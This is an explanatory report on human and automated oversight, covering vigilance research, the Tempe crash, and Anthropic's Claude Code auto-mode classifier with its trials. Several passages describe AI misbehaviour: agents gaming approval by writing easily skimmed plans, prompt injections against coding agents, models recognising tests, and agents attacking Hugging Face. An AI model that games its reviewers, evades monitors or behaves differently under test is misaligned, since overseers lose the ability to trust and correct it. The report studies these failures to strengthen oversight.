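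In Mackworth's Clock Test, a volunteer watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it took a double step. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, double steps came about 12 times per half-hour, or once in roughly 150 steps, and a session usually lasted two hours. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

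*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which volunteers missed more signals over time but still caught more than half. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. But the volunteers had about 30 signals an hour to find, and a person supervising a good AI system may wait days for one.

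People are worse at detecting things that are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When the larger discs were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become more reluctant to report anything. A reviewer who finds three unfamiliar cases among 160 flagged ones sees them at a rate of about 2%, the lowest in that experiment.

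Reluctance and poor discrimination can both lower the detection rate. To separate them, psychologists calculate sensitivity as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An observer who detects 80% of signals with 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.5. If she later detects 60% with 1.3% false alarms, her d′ is still about 2.5, and she has only become more cautious. If her false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to 1.9, which means she is worse at telling signals from everything else. Many studies find mainly the first change, but researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity falls too. She may also have stopped looking for part of the session, which lowers both rates and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

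These experiments are a better model for someone who watches a system run than for someone who reads files. A scan stays on the screen until the radiologist decides, whereas Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment. Complexity also affects detection, but not consistently. In some experiments with 6 to 36 things to watch, detection hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout.

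### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias affects even people who are paying attention. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the suggestion's influence but didn't eliminate it.

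Part of the cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and part is the use of shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites research on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. The programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they are likely to fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a new situation.

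### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a slower problem in chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails, which is when the process is hardest to control.

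Automation also removes the practice that would prepare an operator to step in. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

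Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in seconds doesn't have time to do this.

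Bainbridge concludes that people can't effectively monitor for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm must do it. This supports using a novelty detector. But someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and people are poor at watching an alarm that has worked for years. A plant can require operators to write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

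When a system handles the easy cases and defers the hard ones, better routing leaves the reviewer with fewer ordinary cases. This makes it harder for her to remember what ordinary cases look like. The most successful automation may therefore need the largest investment in training reviewers.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

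| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still, outside the path |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still, outside the path |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
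| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The situation was unfamiliar to the software, even though the drivers said they routinely met people crossing this way and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

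The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

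The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

Uber had removed several safeguards that might have helped, including the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. These switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed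 the sensors worked perfectly.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two employees per car to one, which let it run more cars. The second employee had noted unusual events on a laptop, a job the driver now did on a simpler tablet. Uber had video of its drivers but rarely reviewed it unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

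Over the trip, she had looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing factor. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. The crash is weak evidence for the vigilance decrement, because she chose to watch a television show rather than missing a signal while trying to find it. It is better evidence that people doing a monotonous job are tempted to do something else, and that someone needs to check whether they follow a rule against phones.

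When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's braking active and removed the one-second delay. The updated software also kept an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

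### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The user begins to approve requests without reading them and does less of the underlying work. Her skill and grasp of the situation then decline, so the next mistake is harder to catch.

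The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve, even if nobody intends this. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

The position paper draws on other people's research, and its direct evidence about agents is limited. Much of that evidence is programmers' own accounts of boredom and losing touch with their code. The paper also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but we can't infer from this whether they would be worse at checking an agent's work.

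A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives more direct evidence of skill loss. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. This fits the claim that people perform worse without help once they are used to it. However, the researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the workload or the mix of patients may have changed. The study also didn't measure how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

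Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to approve actions in a plan that is already running. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is a plausible prediction. Testing it properly would mean following reviewers for months and measuring how many planted errors they catch.

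### Remedies with experimental support

The evidence is strongest for breaks. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance, and telling people how they were doing reduced or removed the decline in detection. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These were laboratory tasks, so an organisation should find out how long its own reviewers stay reliable. Rotating reviewers between tasks may help for similar reasons, but it has less direct support, and moving from one queue of approvals to another may not be much of a rest.

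Planted test cases give reviewers practice when real problems are rare. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards tells the screener whether she caught them. This gives her more targets to find and quick feedback. In laboratory studies, people who trained with frequent targets did better later, even when targets had become rare. An organisation could similarly mix old scans into a radiologist's queue or put known errors into an AI agent's proposed actions.

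Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator will stop trusting it. This should be less of a problem if reviewers know that tests exist and are told about each one right after they decide. The organisation must also make sure that a planted harmful action can't run if the reviewer approves it. As with tests of detectors, someone has to think of the test cases, so a reviewer who catches every planted weapon may still miss other dangers.

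Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer can reduce anchoring. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The participants were online volunteers doing a task about the nutritional content of meals, so the size of the effect may be different in a hospital.

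This remedy also works only if the reviewer can answer the question alone. A radiologist can record her opinion of a scan in advance, but a programmer would have to do much of the agent's work to do the same for a 40-step plan. She could still write down first which files the agent should change and which it should leave alone.

### Remedies that people mostly recommend

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for fewer and larger decisions. The agent would work freely within set limits, then present a complete piece of work for review. The vigilance research gives indirect support, because people detect fewer signals when events come faster. But combining 50 small approvals into one may only move the problem, since a single bad change is easy to miss in a long list. Actions that nobody can undo still need their own approval. (A 2026 trial of coding-agent approvals, discussed in the next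 section, gives more direct evidence about such decisions.)

The obvious way to prevent skill loss is to practise without automation. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. A screening service could have radiologists read some scans without the software. The colonoscopy results strengthen the case for this, but they don't show how much practice would be enough. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so training has to cover general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as set responses.

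Reviewers also need the time and authority to refuse. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, who advises companies, as saying that nobody will stop a system if they are penalised for it. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a test result, but the reasoning is sound. A manager who counts cases closed per hour penalises refusals, even if the written policy encourages them. Mitchell and colleagues would also not let anyone who benefits from approval make the decision.

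Reviewers with the authority to intervene also need to be paying attention, and their organization needs to know when they aren't. The driver in Tempe could brake at any time, and Uber's training had prepared her for people crossing away from crosswalks, but she wasn't looking at the road and the company didn't know.

### Signs that review has become a formality

An approval rate near 100% is a reason to investigate, but it can also mean that the system is very good. An audit can show whether the reviewer is missing errors by counting how many there were to find. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the reviewer refuses two, an approval rate of 99.8%. If a careful audit later finds that 20 of the actions were harmful, she caught at most a tenth of them, and her approval rate was far too high. If the audit finds that only the two actions she refused were harmful, she did an excellent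 job with the same approval rate.

Decision times are easier to collect. If a plan takes three minutes to read and the reviewer approves it in five seconds, she hasn't read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow when the work gets more complex. They also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise and whether she disagrees with the agent less as a shift goes on. An experienced reviewer may be fast because she knows what to check, so a short time is best treated as a reason to check her decisions.

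Missed test cases are the most direct evidence that a reviewer is failing to notice errors, provided she is given enough test cases. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has an observed detection rate of 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. One miss is weak evidence, but several in a row, or a cluster late in the shift, justify a break or retraining.

All of these measures are workplace surveillance, and people can learn to satisfy them. A reviewer who knows that the software times her can wait before clicking, and one with a quota of refusals can refuse harmless cases. Using the results to change shifts and workloads, rather than to rank staff, gives reviewers less reason to do this. It also makes sense to look for a pattern across the team before blaming one person. If most reviewers miss planted errors after their hundredth case, the organisation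 is giving them too many cases.

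## Comparing people and automated reviewers on the same decisions

The weaknesses of human reviewers don't by themselves justify replacing them, because an automated reviewer may be worse, or may miss exactly the cases that a person would have caught. An organisation can check for this by giving the same cases to human and automated reviewers and comparing their decisions.

### Designing the comparison

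The test needs harmful and harmless cases whose right answers are known. The organisation gives each case to a person, to the automated reviewer, and to the two working together, and records what each of the three blocks.

Comparing overall catch rates isn't enough. Let a be the share of harmful cases that the automated reviewer catches, and let m be the share of its misses that the person catches. If either of them can block an action, together they catch

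a + (1 − a)m.

The person's catch rate doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the automated reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases and the person catches 50%. If the automated reviewer catches every case she catches, m is 0 and removing her lets no additional harmful cases through. If she catches every case it misses, m is 1 and removing her lets 10% of the harmful cases through.

False alarms need to be measured in the same way, because without harmless cases in the test, a reviewer that blocks everything could get the top score. If the automated reviewer blocks a share f of harmless cases, and the person refuses a share n of those it passes, together they refuse a share f + (1 − f)n of harmless cases.

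These formulas assume that each reviewer behaves the same way alone as when paired with the other. A person who knows that software checks the same actions may read less carefully, and one who sees the software's verdict may adopt it. The test therefore needs a third arm in which the person and the software work together.

Harmful cases in the test should be rare and arrive without warning, since people are worse at catching rare things. The person should have the time and information she would have at work. Some cases should be of kinds that developers didn't prepare the automated reviewer for, and the results for these should be reported separately. The test also has to be large, because m depends only on cases that the automated reviewer misses. If it catches 90%, 1,000 harmful cases leave about 100 for estimating m.

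### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that handles most of these requests instead of the user. The system allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without review. It also allows edits to files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect them later in the version history.

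Other actions, including operating system commands, go to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether each action may run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get the classifier to approve something. It removed the results because a file or web page can contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack the agent. Without this information, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

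The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it decides whether to block the action without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before making a final decision. It checks the action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

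The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

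When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system hands control back to the user, or stops the agent if no one is available to ask. A user is therefore on the loop while watching the agent work, but out of the loop when leaving it to run overnight, unless the agent reaches one of these limits.

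### The trial with 1,053 planted commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made this system the default for most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the trial behind that decision. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if they did. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

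The classifier judged the same commands as the testers. Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937, and it also gives the number that only one of them blocked. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

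Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), about 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so m is about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, or 14%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if each command were a separate test. This suggests that the errors were correlated, with the commands that got past the classifier also being harder for people. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the trial used. If there were only a few dozen, one or two could account for much of the gap.

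The error consistency measure that Geirhos and colleagues used for pictures would be misleading here. Its value is 0.02, which looks like almost no relation between the two reviewers' errors. But auto mode caught so much more than the testers that the value couldn't have exceeded 0.04, even if auto mode had caught everything the testers did.

To see what 0.6 points would mean in practice, suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Auto mode would then catch 89 of the 100 dangerous actions in every million. A person who spent five seconds reviewing each of the million actions would work for about 1,390 hours and, at the trial's rates, would probably catch at most one of the 11 that auto mode missed.

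Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' average of 13.6% therefore depends partly on when the dangerous commands appeared. But even their early rate was far below auto mode's 89%, so fatigue explains only a small part of the difference.

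Anthropic also reports that its users reject 3% of real requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. These figures don't measure how often users catch harmful actions, because most single actions are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan for being poorly designed. But they do suggest that people give plans more thought than individual commands, which gives some support to the advice from Mitchell and colleagues to ask for fewer and larger decisions.

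### How far the result reaches

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. It reduced the risk of bias by using an outside company and by not telling the testers what it was measuring. But it doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier raised false alarms in the trial. The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from an earlier version of the system and from Anthropic's own staff.

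The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project, so a developer whose own database is at risk may well read more carefully than they did. But many real users let commands run without reviewing them. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had given standing permission for some commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests. For these users, auto mode replaces very little human review.

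A more serious limitation is that the testers had no intentions of their own for the agent to misread. In most of the 17% of real cases that the classifier missed, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who made the request knows what she meant, so she is well placed to catch this kind of error. The trial removed this advantage by planting commands that no sensible user would want.

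Users evidently caught such errors in some of the 52 real cases, but these cases can't give a fair estimate of how often users do so. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, so the collection is partly made up of errors that users caught. Others were included because somebody flagged the action afterwards.

The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, but not necessarily unfamiliar. An automated reviewer with rules against deleting data and leaking secrets should catch obvious cases of either. The trial doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of harm that none of its rules describe. The classifier checks whether an action is permitted, so it may block a routine command and allow an unfamiliar one. A novelty score would be a separate check, and the trial provides no evidence that it could do the classifier's job.

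Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison involves real work and real harm, but users chose which mode to use, and a language model graded the harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage without making the mode any safer.

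Simon Willison, an outside programmer who writes often about attacks on coding agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Despite its headline figures, Anthropic still advises users in the August article to review important changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans. The published figures cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about apps that send messages or edit documents.

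### Tests by outside researchers

The first independent evaluation gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests always made the user's aim clear but could leave open which items the agent should touch, how many, or how risky the change was. The agent made 253 changes, and a language model compared each one with a list of what the user had authorised. Its judgements agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 50.

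Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised changes. More than a third of all the changes were of kinds it doesn't review. Among the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Its decisions seemed to depend on how sweeping a change was rather than on whether the user had authorised that particular target.

Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests while Anthropic used real sessions. They tested one agent model in a simulated workplace in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, the gap is so large that a miss rate is nearly meaningless without a description of the cases. A team that often gives its agents vague instructions should expect more misses than the 11% in Anthropic's trial.

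No people reviewed the changes in this test, so it can't show that they would have done better. But the user who made a vague request can often clarify it in a few words. Ji and colleagues suggest that the system might ask for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them. The user could then explain what she meant, without having to review the hundreds of requests where her knowledge makes no difference.

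A second study, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined what reviewers can see. It used 682 development tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% with no approval step to 14.8%, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. In 102 further tasks, an ordinary-looking command ran a program with a hidden harmful effect. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these without approval and 62.7% with auto mode.

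These figures are only a rough guide to Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and the runs without approval used different software around the agent. They were also testing their own rival system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a language model a short report of the changes, and undoes them if the model rejects them. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of the first set of tasks and 7.8% of the second. Caper blocked the command in only 1.0% of harmless tasks that were otherwise identical to the second set. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of them.

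This suggests one reason people and automated reviewers might make the same mistakes. If both read only the text of a command, neither can see a danger that isn't in the text, so a second reviewer with the same information adds little, however carefully she reads. Seeing the effects might help a human reviewer too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to another computer, so it has to cut the connection or simulate a reply.

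Anthropic also paid two outside organisations to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to testing unfamiliar dangers. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 prompt injections ten times on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The reviewer may have contributed little to this result, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks on average without it.

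OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer makes the agent stop for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users, which is no evidence of good judgement if they were approving requests without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

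Independent researchers have measured the automated reviewers several times, but the 13.6% figure for people is based mainly on one company's trial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that no earlier work had examined how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The evidence from breast screening is stronger because researchers have compared complete screening procedures on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

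The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 and two read each one with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the usual reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that condition, but the result doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

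Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it (sensitivity). The radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups (specificity). With AI support, they had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Much of the gain in sensitivity might come from cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. Screening with AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. Finding the extra cancers early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women didn't need, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish these outcomes.

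MASAI supports removing the second reader, but not the first, from most mammograms, since a radiologist still read every one. The trial can't measure how much the radiologists' errors overlap with the software's, because each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two arrangements.

To see which problems each reviewer catches, researchers need a paired design like the one in Anthropic's trial. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier example, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. A randomised trial shows what happens once people know about the software and change how they work. An organisation with enough cases would ideally do the paired study first, then randomly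 assign teams to the old and new arrangements. Anthropic hasn't reported a trial that randomly assigns teams in this way.

The MASAI rule also depends on how suspicious the software rates a mammogram, not on how unfamiliar the mammogram is. In the study of different versions, about 55% of interval cancers had scores below 10, so under the MASAI rule only one radiologist would have read them. A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but did no better on interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader.

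### Do people and AI do better together?

Many researchers have compared people, AI systems and the two combined on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

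Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average g of −0.23 (confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation would have done better to use the stronger one alone.

The average combines opposite effects. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), g was +0.46 in experiments where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore bad advice, while people who are worse at it than the AI may overrule the AI when it is right.

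*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update from the same research group, reports similar results with newer systems. Across 1,955 results, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with a g of −0.35. The results varied widely, and about 94% of the variation among the 171 reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, and that combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions but improved it on creating content.

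Comparing combinations of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone also makes the combinations look slightly worse than they are. Both scores are uncertain, so when people and AI are about equally good, the higher score tends to be the one that benefited more from luck.

These results differ from those of the trial of planted commands, where adding the person raised the catch rate a little, because in most of the pooled experiments the person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. The trial's 89.6% assumes that either reviewer can block a command and neither can overrule the other, so the pair can't catch less than auto mode alone. If a block had needed the tester's agreement, and the testers had behaved as they did in the trial, the pair would have caught only the 137 commands that both blocked, or 13.0%. A warning from the classifier would probably have made the testers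 more careful, but an organisation that lets tired reviewers overrule a good automated check could still end up less safe than one with no human reviewers.

Little of this research concerns unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Han Liu and colleagues, who tested people working with an AI system on out-of-distribution examples in three difficult tasks. The teams did no better than the AI alone. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally make up for a model's weakness on unfamiliar inputs, but it comes from only one experiment, and the systems tested are now five years old.

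An organisation that expects unfamiliar cases should therefore measure m for them separately. Suppose its automated reviewer catches 60% of the harmful unfamiliar cases and a person catches 30% of those it misses. Keeping the person would then raise the catch rate for these cases from 60% to 72%, even if she added almost nothing on familiar ones.

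## Overseeing a system more capable than its reviewers

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can still catch some of its mistakes. As the system improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but she may not recognise the ones that remain. Comparing human reviewers with automated ones also requires cases with known answers, which nobody has for some of the hardest work.

### What changes when the system is better

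Fewer inputs defeat a better system, and this can make a review harmful even if the reviewer is as good as before. Suppose that she corrects 80% of the errors she sees and spoils 3% of the right answers. If the system gets 10% of 10,000 cases wrong, she corrects 800 errors and adds 270. If it gets 1% wrong, she corrects 80 and adds 297. With an error rate e, a share c of errors corrected and a share s of right answers spoiled, her review reduces the number of errors only if

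e > s / (c + s),

which here is 3.6%. Below that rate, she has to overrule the system less readily or see only doubtful cases. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so her review may still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects are much worse than those she adds.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that training a model on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that people miss. Suppose a reviewer would catch 60 of a model's 100 mistakes, and training removes 55 of those 60 and none of the others. She would then catch 5 of the remaining 45, or 11%, although her skill hasn't changed.

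Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI agent might write a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) and give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to check for this.

Speed is another problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions in five days, according to Fortune (2026), and most of those actions failed. A person who spent five seconds on each action would have needed about 24 hours without a break to read them all. Five seconds is probably too short to tell a harmless failure from a step towards a break-in.

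Finally, a capable system may be able to tell a test from real use. If it passes all 3,000 test cases, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, as long as it behaves the same way in use. A system that behaved well only because it recognised the tests would also pass all 3,000. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines a model's internal workings, might eventually distinguish the two systems, but researchers have mostly tried it on simple artificial cases.

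### Why people might still judge individual cases

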